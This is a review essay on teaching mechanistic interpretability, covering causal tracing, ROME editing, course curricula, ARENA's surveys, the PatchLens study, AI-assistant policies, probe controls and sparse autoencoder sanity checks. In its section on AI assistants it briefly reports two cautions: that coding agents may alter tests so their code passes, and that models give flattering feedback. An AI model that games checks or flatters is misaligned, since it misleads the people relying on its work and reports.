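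3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but sets the state at one layer and one token back to its clean value. The model finishes from there.
4. The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and token, and then for many other facts.

Two differences in probability summarise the result. If $P(o)$ is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ its probability after restoring state $h$, then

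$$\text{total effect} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.38 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.55 and the indirect effect is 0.33, so restoring one state recovers 60 per cent of the probability that the noise removed.

Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points on average, or nearly half. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from them. The new finding was the strong effect at the subject's last token. This is the first position at which the model has processed the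 whole name, so it is a plausible place to look up what the name refers to.

To find out whether MLPs or attention caused the effect at the last subject token, they restored the outputs of each separately. The effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention.

They then restored a clean state while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, so they must influence the answer through later MLPs. The effect of states in higher layers depended little on the MLPs, presumably because the lookup had already happened. Blocking attention in the same way did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

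From these results Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, and did not claim that each fact has its own layer. *But is it really in Rome*, a LessWrong post, makes the related point that an implementation that restores ten layers at a time can't single out one layer as where a fact is stored.

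#### Editing the fact

ROME tests the proposal by trying to write a new fact into one of these MLPs. Inside an MLP, the first matrix and the nonlinear function produce a vector $k$, and the second matrix $W$ turns it into the output $Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is a key that identifies the subject and the output is the stored value. These keys and values are different from the ones in attention.

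To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researcher needs a key $k_*$ and a new value $v_*$. The key is the average of $k$ at the last token of "Space Needle" when the name follows various short random texts. The value comes from an optimisation. It searches for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else. One formula then changes the weights:

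$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys are common. Including it in the formula keeps changes to the values returned for other keys as small as possible.

A small case shows what the update does. Let $C$ and $W$ both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (3, 2)$. The old output for this key is (1, 0), so $\Lambda = (2, 2)$ and

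$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Key | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a similar subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.8, 2.0) |

The unrelated subject keeps its old value, but the similar one receives 60 per cent of the edit. In a real model, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris might also move other Seattle landmarks there.

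This is why the choice of test matters. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time after a ROME edit, and 88.1 per cent when the question was reworded. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did nearly as well, with 99.6 and 82.1 per cent. Neither method did much harm to unrelated facts, but Meng and colleagues considered that measure insensitive because damage is most likely among related subjects, so they built a harder set with questions about neighbouring subjects. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-J learned every new fact but answered nearly 90 per cent of the neighbouring questions wrongly.

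Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers. It generalised best at layer 18, close to the site they had traced. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts, but later work challenged that inference.

#### How Northeastern teaches it

Causal tracing is easy to misdescribe. Northeastern University's week 5 tutorial has students add noise to all the token vectors, whereas Meng and colleagues added it only to those of the subject. The difference matters because noise on "is in downtown" would also hide that the prompt is about a location. Restoring the clean state at "Needle" might then fail to recover the answer, even if that state contained everything the model had learned about the landmark.

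The tutorial also places the decisive MLPs in layers 5 to 10. That range doesn't include layer 15, where the effect peaked in GPT-2 XL. It fits GPT-J better, because *Does Localization Inform Editing* (2023) gives layer 6 as ROME's default for that model.

In his lecture that week, Bau (2026) mentioned the noise but demonstrated the experiment with two real names. He gave GPT-J sentences about what Miles Davis and Yo-Yo Ma play, then copied the state at "Davis" to the position of "Ma", one layer at a time. When he copied it at the last layer, the model's answer was still "cello". Around layer 12 or 13, the answer changed to "trumpet". At the first layer, neither instrument was likely, because the input was in effect about someone called Yo-Yo Davis.

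A student had expected the latest layers to have the most influence. Bau said that the model's prediction comes from the last token of the sentence, and that by about layer 20 the relevant information has already left the musician's name, so changing the state there comes too late. He added that this was a single pair and that a researcher would need to run hundreds more.

Bau used a second pair of sentences, about which sport Shaquille O'Neal and Megan Rapinoe play, to distinguish information that is present from information that the model uses. Copying the state at "plays" from one sentence to the other didn't change the answer, but he still expected a probe to find some difference between basketball and soccer at that word.

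### Why ARENA could leave it out

McDougall said he left causal tracing out of ARENA because it wasn't a particularly active area, though he may have meant causal scrubbing. If he did mean causal tracing, he left out the method from the one paper that five university courses have in common.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because ARENA's participants learn the same basic experiment on a different task. According to *Finding circuits in language models*, arena-in-12-weeks' companion to the ARENA exercises, they use activation patching to test where GPT-2 small carries the information needed for indirect object identification. The companion also introduces noising, denoising and path patching. Students who can do this need only a few changes to run a causal trace. Bau's own demonstration uses two real names, so it is closer to this kind of patching than to causal tracing with noise.

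McDougall was also partly right about the research. Some people who edit models now skip causal tracing, the experiment that motivated the ROME editing method. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in language models, applied ROME at a software library's default layer, so it did not need the tracing, though this is only one example.

The paper by Meng and colleagues suits a seminar because students can challenge its argument at several points: the claim about where facts are stored, the proposed mechanism, and the attempt to confirm it by changing the weights. Some instructors assign other readings that help students do this. Northeastern University's Actionable Interpretability pairs the paper with an evaluation of edited language models, and Berkeley's group read it with Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to patching. In *Seminar* at DFKI, Ostermann and al Ghussin list it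 beside the paper that disputes the link between locating a fact and editing it. Local ties may also matter, since two of the five courses are at Bau's university.

Indirect object identification is probably the better choice for a coding exercise, because students have to discover several kinds of attention head and how they interact. However, they get less practice with MLPs, which are central to the account of factual recall but are not part of that circuit.

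### Exchange between universities and outside curricula

ARENA's material on function vectors came from academic research. Todd and colleagues gave a model pairs of opposites, such as "big" and "small", and extracted a vector from the outputs of its attention heads. When they inserted the vector into a new prompt, "The word 'fast' means", the model output "slow", although the prompt contained no examples. A vector from English examples also worked on French and German. McDougall built ARENA's exercises on this paper with help from some of its authors. Neural Mechanics students read the same paper in week 5, according to Northeastern University, and heard a guest lecture from Eric Todd in April.

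Bau's lab, in turn, took inspiration for its *Mech Interp Puzzles* (2026) from McDougall's Monthly Algorithmic Challenges at ARENA. Each puzzle is a small trained network whose algorithm the solver has to work out. In one, the network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. In another, it finds the largest number in a list, and a harder version uses two-digit numbers, with each digit given to the model as a separate token. The lab provides the weights and a starter notebook.

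None of the eight schedules in the table lists ARENA's exercises. Where a course and ARENA both teach the indirect object circuit, they most likely both took it from Wang and colleagues' paper.

Companies contribute lecturers as well as papers. Students in CS 221M heard from Geiger of Goodfire and from Jack Lindsey, first author of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. His co-author Josh Batson spoke about the same work in Stanford's *CS25*, a lecture series on transformers. Berkeley's group read the paper in its thirteenth week. Students therefore get early access to some of the newest methods from the company researchers who developed them, but they also hear about a method first from its advocates.

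Blog and forum posts now appear on reading lists next to conference papers. Berkeley's students read two essays by Nanda and the original account of causal scrubbing, all from the Alignment Forum. Geva and Gottesman's optional reading includes the LessWrong post that introduced the logit lens, and the DFKI list includes the same post and two by Anthropic.

Other courses, both inside and outside universities, use some of the same texts. *Unit 6* of BlueDot's online course includes *Zoom In*, the introduction to circuits by Olah and colleagues that Berkeley's group read in its third week. It also pairs a list of ways interpretability might be useful with a post that rejects nearly all of them. The University of Edinburgh's language-processing course, *ATNLP*, assigns parts of the review of interpretability for AI safety that the Berkeley group read first.

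### The core reaches a textbook

By late 2026 a textbook on a broader subject also covered the same methods. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), written for a graduate course at Leiden University on language models that act as agents, includes a chapter on mechanistic interpretability. The chapter covers, in order, the residual stream, superposition, the logit lens, circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders.

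The chapter also uses familiar examples, illustrating circuits with induction heads and the indirect object circuit. It uses ROME to illustrate patching, which it introduces with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. An instructor who had never taught the subject could base a week's lecture on this chapter, and the students would then recognise most of what ARENA or a specialised seminar covers.

Unlike the courses, the chapter has no section on steering, and it places probing under "concept-based" interpretability, separate from mechanistic work. It also has a long section on the logit lens, with several variants, although half of the eight courses don't mention it.

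A textbook can also make terms look more settled than they are. Van Duijn and colleagues treat activation patching, causal tracing and interchange interventions as names for one technique. All three replace a state and observe the output. But causal tracing, as Meng and colleagues defined it, relies on noise, and an interchange intervention needs an algorithm that predicts the new output. A student who learned the terms as synonyms might not notice that Zhang and Nanda's doubts are only about the noise, or that restoring an old answer is an easier test than producing a predicted new one.

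The chapter also wrongly says that Meng and colleagues patched "knowledge neurons". They restored whole states and the outputs of entire MLPs, and they distinguished their view of the MLP as a memory from an earlier view based on single neurons.

Other instructors are applying the methods to new subjects. In a Saarland seminar that began in October 2026, Maurer, Kuan and Abdelsalam (2026) have students design small experiments on models that write code, to find out what the models represent about a program. At Leiden, the interpretability chapter is optional and isn't part of the standard 14-lecture course. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that such advanced chapters may suit a thesis better than a course.

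## Which skills students gain and how this has been measured

Courses in mechanistic interpretability aim to teach five main skills: coding with a model's internals, designing controls, reading papers critically, choosing research questions, and writing. Each skill needs a different kind of assessment.

| Skill | Where students practise it | How someone checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with model internals | ARENA's exercises | Automatic tests |
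| Designing controls | Weekly experiments in Neural Mechanics | Comments from classmates, mentors and instructors |
| Reading critically | Reviewer roles in Wallace's seminar | A rubric |
| Choosing questions | Project pitches in Neural Mechanics | Class discussion using five criteria |
| Writing | Drafts in Neural Mechanics, reports in Boston | Peer review and instructors' comments |

These checks measure how well a student performs on a course, but not how much of that ability the student already had. ARENA comes closer to measuring a gain because it surveys participants at the start and end of the programme.

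### ARENA's surveys

ARENA participants rate their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) before the first day and again on the last day. All 26 people who finished the May–June 2026 programme answered, and ARENA reports that their average rating for mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.4. The table compares this cohort with the previous two.

| | September–October 2025 | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
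|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Interpretability, before and after | 3.7, 6.1 | 3.7, 7.0 | 3.7, 6.4 |
| Identifying circuits, before and after | 4.2, 7.9 | 4.2, 8.7 | 4.3, 7.9 |
| Estimated weeks to learn the interpretability material alone | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Estimated weeks to learn all the taught material alone | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

Elsewhere in its reports, ARENA gives slightly different values for two of these figures: a starting average of 3.4 for autumn 2025 and a final average of 6.3 for summer 2026.

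Ratings rose substantially in all three cohorts, so the increase is unlikely to be specific to one group. The differences between cohorts are much harder to interpret. The January group finished 0.6 points above the summer group, but by summer ARENA had added material to the interpretability week without extending it beyond five days. The summer group also included more doctoral researchers from outside AI safety, who may have been stricter about what counts as expertise. In a group of 26, six people rating themselves two or three points higher would have closed the gap.

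Ratings for specific tasks ended higher than the general one. Confidence in building a one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2 in the summer cohort, with 16 of the 26 participants giving themselves a 10. That rise is plausible, since they had just built one. The rating for circuits needs more caution because participants had followed a guided replication of a known circuit, which is good preparation for similar work but doesn't show that they could find a circuit nobody had described. Self-ratings also can't establish ARENA's claim, made after the January programme, that its teaching had turned beginners into "competent practitioners" who could contribute to research.

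The estimate of 9.6 weeks is the sum of participants' estimates for the four taught weeks and excludes the project week. Participants were guessing how long the material would have taken them to learn alone, which they hadn't tried. If their guesses are right, they learned it about 2.4 times as fast at ARENA. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, and another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of it alone. For people like these, whether they would have finished alone matters more than how long it would have taken.

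The estimate for the interpretability week fell by about a third between autumn 2025 and summer 2026. AI assistants may have made studying alone faster, or some summer participants may have covered only about half of the material and so had less to relearn. ARENA doesn't offer an explanation.

#### Three limits

Self-ratings are hard to compare over time because learning changes how participants use the scale. A participant who rates herself 4 at the start and 6 at the end may by then realise that her starting level was a 2. The survey records a gain of two points, but by her later standard she gained four. Some participants in autumn 2025 raised this problem, and ARENA acknowledged that it was difficult to solve.

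In the next two surveys, ARENA therefore asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been. In January, roughly equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low or about right. In summer, most said their ratings had been broadly accurate, a significant minority said too low, and two said too high. If the summer participants were right, the recorded gain is more likely to be slightly too large than too small. But these answers are also self-assessments, and participants gave them on the last day of a programme they had mostly enjoyed.

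Selection limits how far the results apply to other students. ARENA chose the summer cohort using a coding test and interviews, and accepted few applicants. Twelve of the 26 participants held or were working towards a doctorate, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. An undergraduate who starts the free exercises at home might progress much more slowly.

The lack of a control group matters more, because without one even a perfect test of skill wouldn't show what ARENA added. Motivated people who spend five weeks on almost any good course will improve. ARENA could get a useful comparison by giving the same practical test, a few months later, to participants and to applicants who narrowly missed a place.

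Jobs are a more objective outcome, but they are hard to credit to the programme. At the end of the summer, six participants had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety, all secured before ARENA began. Another six were in hiring processes, only two of which came about through being at ARENA.

ARENA's published ratings also provide little evidence of whether participants learned to use controls or choose questions. The nearest evidence comes from comments on a different part of the course, the week on evaluating language models. Some participants had learned to build an evaluation but wanted clearer guidance on what makes one strong, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

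### When philosophers tried the logit lens

A workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students shows this difficulty in more detail. None had a background in machine-learning research. Lincroft and colleagues had them work through a notebook on the logit lens and then use it on a question of their own, before designing the browser tool PatchLens.

Ten students completed the independent exploration, and nine of them found signs of something potentially interesting. One student examined whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, using a prompt that listed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" and ended with "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The prompt was clever, but the student couldn't see how to draw a general conclusion about the model from one example.

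The students had trouble with the programming, which required them to read function signatures and chain commands even for a simple question. But Lincroft and colleagues concluded that experiment design was the main barrier. The logit lens works best when the next word is a single predictable token, and a student studying rhyme had to rewrite a prompt because the model predicted a common word that didn't rhyme. Another student produced so many variations that there were too many graphs to read. Better code would help a student run a proper test of the stereotype idea, but the student would still have to choose a set of occupations in advance, write comparison prompts without the gendered pairs, and come up with a way to score the results.

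Several students also wanted to intervene on the model, because the logit lens could only point to interesting behaviour. They seem to have learned the distinction between what a model represents and what it uses by encountering the method's limits. Lectures don't always teach this distinction as well. In a later pilot, several of the ten philosophy students didn't retain the difference between the logit lens and patching after a short introduction to both.

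The workshop students who began most confident that they could explain how a language model produces text became less confident, though they still made competent observations. On a survey like ARENA's, such students could show a loss even after learning something important.

### The PatchLens experiment

The same team, Lincroft and colleagues, ran the study with the strongest design in this area, though it tested a one-hour introduction instead of a course. They recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to one of two browser tools. After exclusions, 32 people had used PatchLens, which offers the logit lens and activation patching, and 29 had used Transformer Explainer, which shows the architecture of a small model, GPT-2, as it processes text.

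Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. In one, a model writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, and the participant has to say what that figure means. The right answer is that the model generated it in the same way as the rest of the sentence. Each question had four options, so random guessing would average 3.25 correct answers.

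| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 29 |
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Prompts written from scratch, in total | 78 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.78 points lower to 0.34 points higher. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which tool taught more. The interval is consistent with a sizeable advantage for Transformer Explainer, but with at most a very small one for PatchLens.

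The observed gap may not reflect the teaching. Three of the four answers to one question, including the right one, used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial didn't teach. Removing that question reduced the gap to 0.91. People assigned to Transformer Explainer also started out more interested in learning about AI, but adjusting for that and another imbalance left the gap at 1.28, so their greater interest isn't an obvious explanation.

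The test also had little to do with interpretability. To be fair to both tools, Lincroft and colleagues asked only about material that either could teach. No question required participants to interpret a patching result or choose a control, so a PatchLens user could have become good at these skills without scoring higher. Because nobody took the test beforehand, the scores compare the groups after an hour but don't measure how much anyone learned.

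#### Writing their own prompts

The two groups differed most clearly in how they used the tools. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Both tools accepted any text, but almost all the prompts run in Transformer Explainer were its default sentence with a few words added.

The design of the tools explains at least part of this. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests that users try a prompt of their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and nine of its users never ran a prompt.

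PatchLens users also tended to keep the form of the tutorial's questions and change the content. The tutorial used a prompt about a favourite colour to show that the model has access only to what is in the text. One participant asked about a favourite pet instead, and then asked for their mother's name, claiming to have told the model the day before. Fourteen people made up their own arithmetic patterns after seeing an example. Adapting examples is a useful step for beginners, because the familiar form gives them an idea of what result to expect. It is still far from designing a controlled experiment, since the tutorial already set what to vary.

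The examples used in a course matter. If every example is a single striking prompt, students will probably write more prompts like it. A tutorial that always paired a prompt with a control might lead students to do the same, though nobody has tested this.

#### A warning about self-ratings

PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did, but answered fewer questions correctly (57 per cent compared with 67 per cent). Neither difference is conclusive. Within each group, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52.

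ARENA's ratings may work in a similar way. They probably give some indication of which participants know more, but using them to decide which of two teaching methods works better would be risky, because a method that makes people feel more capable could get higher ratings without teaching them more.

### Northeastern's unpublished study

A study of a full university course would provide important missing evidence. Northeastern University invited students in Neural Mechanics to join a study of the course's learning outcomes. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

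The course produces unusually good material for such a study because each team leaves a record of its weekly findings, code and drafts. A researcher could check whether later experiments include more controls than earlier ones, or whether a team abandoned a claim after a test contradicted it. Teams also had less reason to hide failed experiments, since Northeastern University counted careful negative results as a success.

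It would be harder to measure what each student had learned. A team's mentor may have suggested the best control, and the students who volunteer for the study may be the keenest. A short individual test at the start and end of term would help. Students could read a plausible patching result with a hidden flaw, such as a pair of prompts that differ in two ways, and explain the flaw. ARENA already has a similar exercise on a failed steering experiment, but uses it for teaching rather than assessment.

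### Rules and advice on AI assistants

Skill has become harder to infer from finished work since students began using AI assistants. Passing a test in an ARENA exercise used to be fair evidence that the student could write the function, but now an assistant may have written it.

ARENA used to recommend that people do the exercises without GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, because details such as the exact matrix multiplications in attention are important for a thorough understanding. In early 2026 McDougall wrote that some of this still held, but that he now leaned towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster. They could then pick out the exercises that seemed worth completing themselves. The new course website has an assistant in the sidebar.

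McDougall thinks the course still offers things that a paper and a coding assistant don't: notebooks he has checked, explanations in a sensible order, links to the rest of the field, and exercises on how experiments go wrong. He warns that an AI agent asked to keep improving its code may change the tests so that the code passes. Coding with AI agents was among the summer participants' most frequent requests for new material.

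Nanda is more emphatic, and said in an interview with Wiblin that anyone trying to enter a field without using language models was making a mistake, though he also warned against using them blindly for everything. His guide tells learners to explain each technique to a model in their own words, ask for criticism, and repeat until they have it right. Because models tend to give flattering feedback, he suggests pretending that someone else wrote the explanation. He also has learners ask for coding exercises with blank functions, much like ARENA's, and compare answers from several models.

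He lets applicants to his MATS group use AI for code and writing because he wants to know how well they will do research with the tools they would normally have. They remain responsible for the quality of their work, and he rejects applications that read like careless AI output.

Mueller's course at Boston University had a stricter policy on AI use. He supported AI as a tool but not as a replacement for learning, and students who used it to do a substantial part of their nightly reactions or final project would break the university's academic integrity rules. He suggested that anyone planning to do most of the assignments this way drop the course and free a place for someone on the long waitlist. Neither Stanford's syllabus for CS 221M nor Northeastern University's page for Wallace's seminar sets out a rule on AI use.

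The difference between ARENA and Boston makes sense because they use the work for different purposes. ARENA gives no grades, so a participant who skips the thinking mainly misses out on learning. At Boston, Mueller had to grade the reactions, which were meant to show that students had read the paper and thought about it before class.

### What studies of other learners suggest

No published trial has tested AI assistants on students of interpretability, but researchers have studied them in related subjects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects trials that compare how well people perform while using AI with how well they later perform without it.

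The case most like ARENA is a trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster. Within that group, engineers who stayed engaged with the problem tended to retain more than those who delegated it. But they chose their own way of working, so the stronger learners may have been the ones who chose to engage.

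A larger trial by Bastani and colleagues, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, compared two versions of an AI assistant. An ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered later exam scores by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores by 127 per cent and did not detectably lower exam scores. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, with the gains concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts.

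Fan concludes that the results fit the idea that learning depends on who does the thinking, but that the trials haven't proved it. The trials assigned people to use different tools rather than different ways of thinking.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 per cent of the students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code right after the session, compared with 48 per cent of those who used it. At a later test, 41 per cent of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Remembering a line isn't the same as understanding it, but a student who remembers nothing of an experiment's code will struggle to say what could have gone wrong in it.

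*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 competitive programmers, also distinguishes AI that replaces practice from AI that adds to it. It relies on indirect signs of who used AI, such as fewer attempts per solved problem.

### What to practise by hand

Students of interpretability probably need to write attention and activation patching by hand at least once, mainly so that they can judge whether someone else's version works. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, for example, a student can know in advance that replacing all of the landmark's token vectors before the first layer must give an effect of 1. If an assistant's code is off by one position, perhaps because it does not account for a marker at the start of the text, this check will fail. A student who has only asked for a heat map may miss the error and spend a week trying to explain the faulty result.

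After that, there seems little harm in delegating the code that loads a model, repeats an experiment over many prompts or draws a plot. These tasks take up time that students could spend deciding what to run, which the philosophy workshop suggests is what beginners most need to practice. Coding assistants are likely to worsen the imbalance between running experiments and choosing them, because they make it easy to produce graphs that no one has a reason to look at.

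When choosing controls, students could reasonably start by writing down the ways their result could be wrong, as Nanda recommends, and then ask an assistant what they missed. They would practise judging their own results and still benefit from the wider range of material the assistant draws on. Beginners may also need quite specific feedback. In another trial that Fan describes, by Alsaiari and colleagues, students' odds of revising their work were about three times as high after direct advice as after questions that only prompted reflection.

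Reading can be divided similarly between the student and a language model. Nanda has learners use a model to help them skim papers, but they still read the paper they are studying in full. From a summary of the dispute over attention, a student could learn that Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text, but wouldn't get practice in noticing such a problem in a paper that nobody has criticised yet.

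An AI assistant can supply twenty project ideas in a minute, so it matters more that students can reject all but the best. Nanda's exercise of rating ideas before seeing a mentor's scores would work here too, with the assistant's ranking also hidden until the end.

The first outline of the argument, with the claim, the evidence for it and the strongest alternative explanation, is the part of writing most worth doing unaided. A student who gets stuck there has often found a missing experiment. If an AI assistant writes the paragraph, fluent prose can hide that gap, and the student may not notice it until a reviewer points it out.

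## The assumptions that courses pass on, and the evidence against them

Students learn how to interpret a result partly from where an exercise stops. If it ends when a probe reaches 97 per cent accuracy or a patch changes the model's output from "Rome" to "Paris", they may assume they have found part of the model's mechanism. They pick up other assumptions from the choice of model, the dates of the papers on a reading list and the way an instructor defines the field.

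### What a probe can read, the model uses

Probing exercises usually end with an accuracy for each layer, and it is tempting to conclude that the model uses the property where accuracy is highest. But accuracy can mislead even about what a layer represents, as Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they designed a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. "Cat" might always be an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them word by word. Selectivity is the gap between the two accuracies:

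$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}.$$

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 (before rounding) |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two largest probes beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on real parts of speech but by more than 21 points on random labels. Their accuracy therefore reveals little about ELMo, because they could have memorised much of the task. Using a smaller hidden layer helped a good deal, but dropout, the most common way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help.

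Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is often enough to guess its part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to their design because the control task gives "love" only one label, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. It argues that this makes the task unlike language and rewards pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which avoids having to tune the probe's size.

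Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to classify hidden states by whether patching them recovers an answer. States early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

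Even a perfectly selective probe may read something that the model doesn't use. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that named a time and a day of the week. At the word for the day, late times shifted the activation slightly towards the next day and early times towards the previous one. Yet moving the activation along that path hardly changed the model's predictions about the hour. Moving it along a different part of the same early–late difference shifted the predicted hour by one to two hours. A difference that a probe can read is a reasonable place to start looking for something the model uses, but students have to intervene on the activation to find out which part matters.

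Several courses teach the random-label check. MIT's students ran it in 2020, Huang's Saarland seminar assigned a reading on it, and Neural Mechanics covers it in week 6. It guards against the probe memorising labels. A student who has learned only this check could still claim that the model uses whatever a selective probe finds.

### A feature is one direction, and an autoencoder finds it

In ARENA's toy exercise, the sparse autoencoder finds all five features that the students know are there. Students could reasonably expect the same from an autoencoder trained on a language model. That expectation depends on two assumptions, one about the shape of features and one about sparse autoencoders.

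#### Features with more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. If the days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the far right, then Monday is at 1 on the horizontal axis, but Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, so that axis alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. With both coordinates, every day has its own position, and adding two days means rotating by two sevenths of a turn.

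Any two separate features also span two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues needed a stricter definition. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test because they can vary independently. The weekday circle came much closer to passing than typical groups of autoencoder directions did.

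Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for each active feature, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar directions instead of two axes. The researchers grouped similar directions and looked at each group's shape. A student who inspected those directions one at a time might see seven unrelated features and miss the circle. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the view that the models use the circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

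Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle represents time continuously, but Gupta and colleagues later found something closer to seven separate states. When they moved an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at a constant speed, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. In 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the activations clustered around the seven days and left the space between them empty. Sentences that were ambiguous between two days did not fill the gaps either.

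#### Autoencoders and random baselines

It is easiest to test whether autoencoders recover features when the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four leading autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

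This helps explain why the toy exercise gives such encouraging results. It has 2.5 features per dimension, while Korznikov and colleagues used 32, which is closer to the size of the dictionaries researchers train in practice. Their result still leaves some hope for the method, since the fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common.

Real models have no list of true features, so the same team compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training they had restricted, either by fixing some parts at random values or by keeping each direction close to a random starting point. If the standard tests detect learned features, the ordinary autoencoders should have scored much higher.

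| Test | Fully trained autoencoders | Handicapped autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One version could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, so it was not purely random and may have learned something useful. But a student who reported any score in the middle column on its own would have little evidence that the autoencoder had found the model's features.

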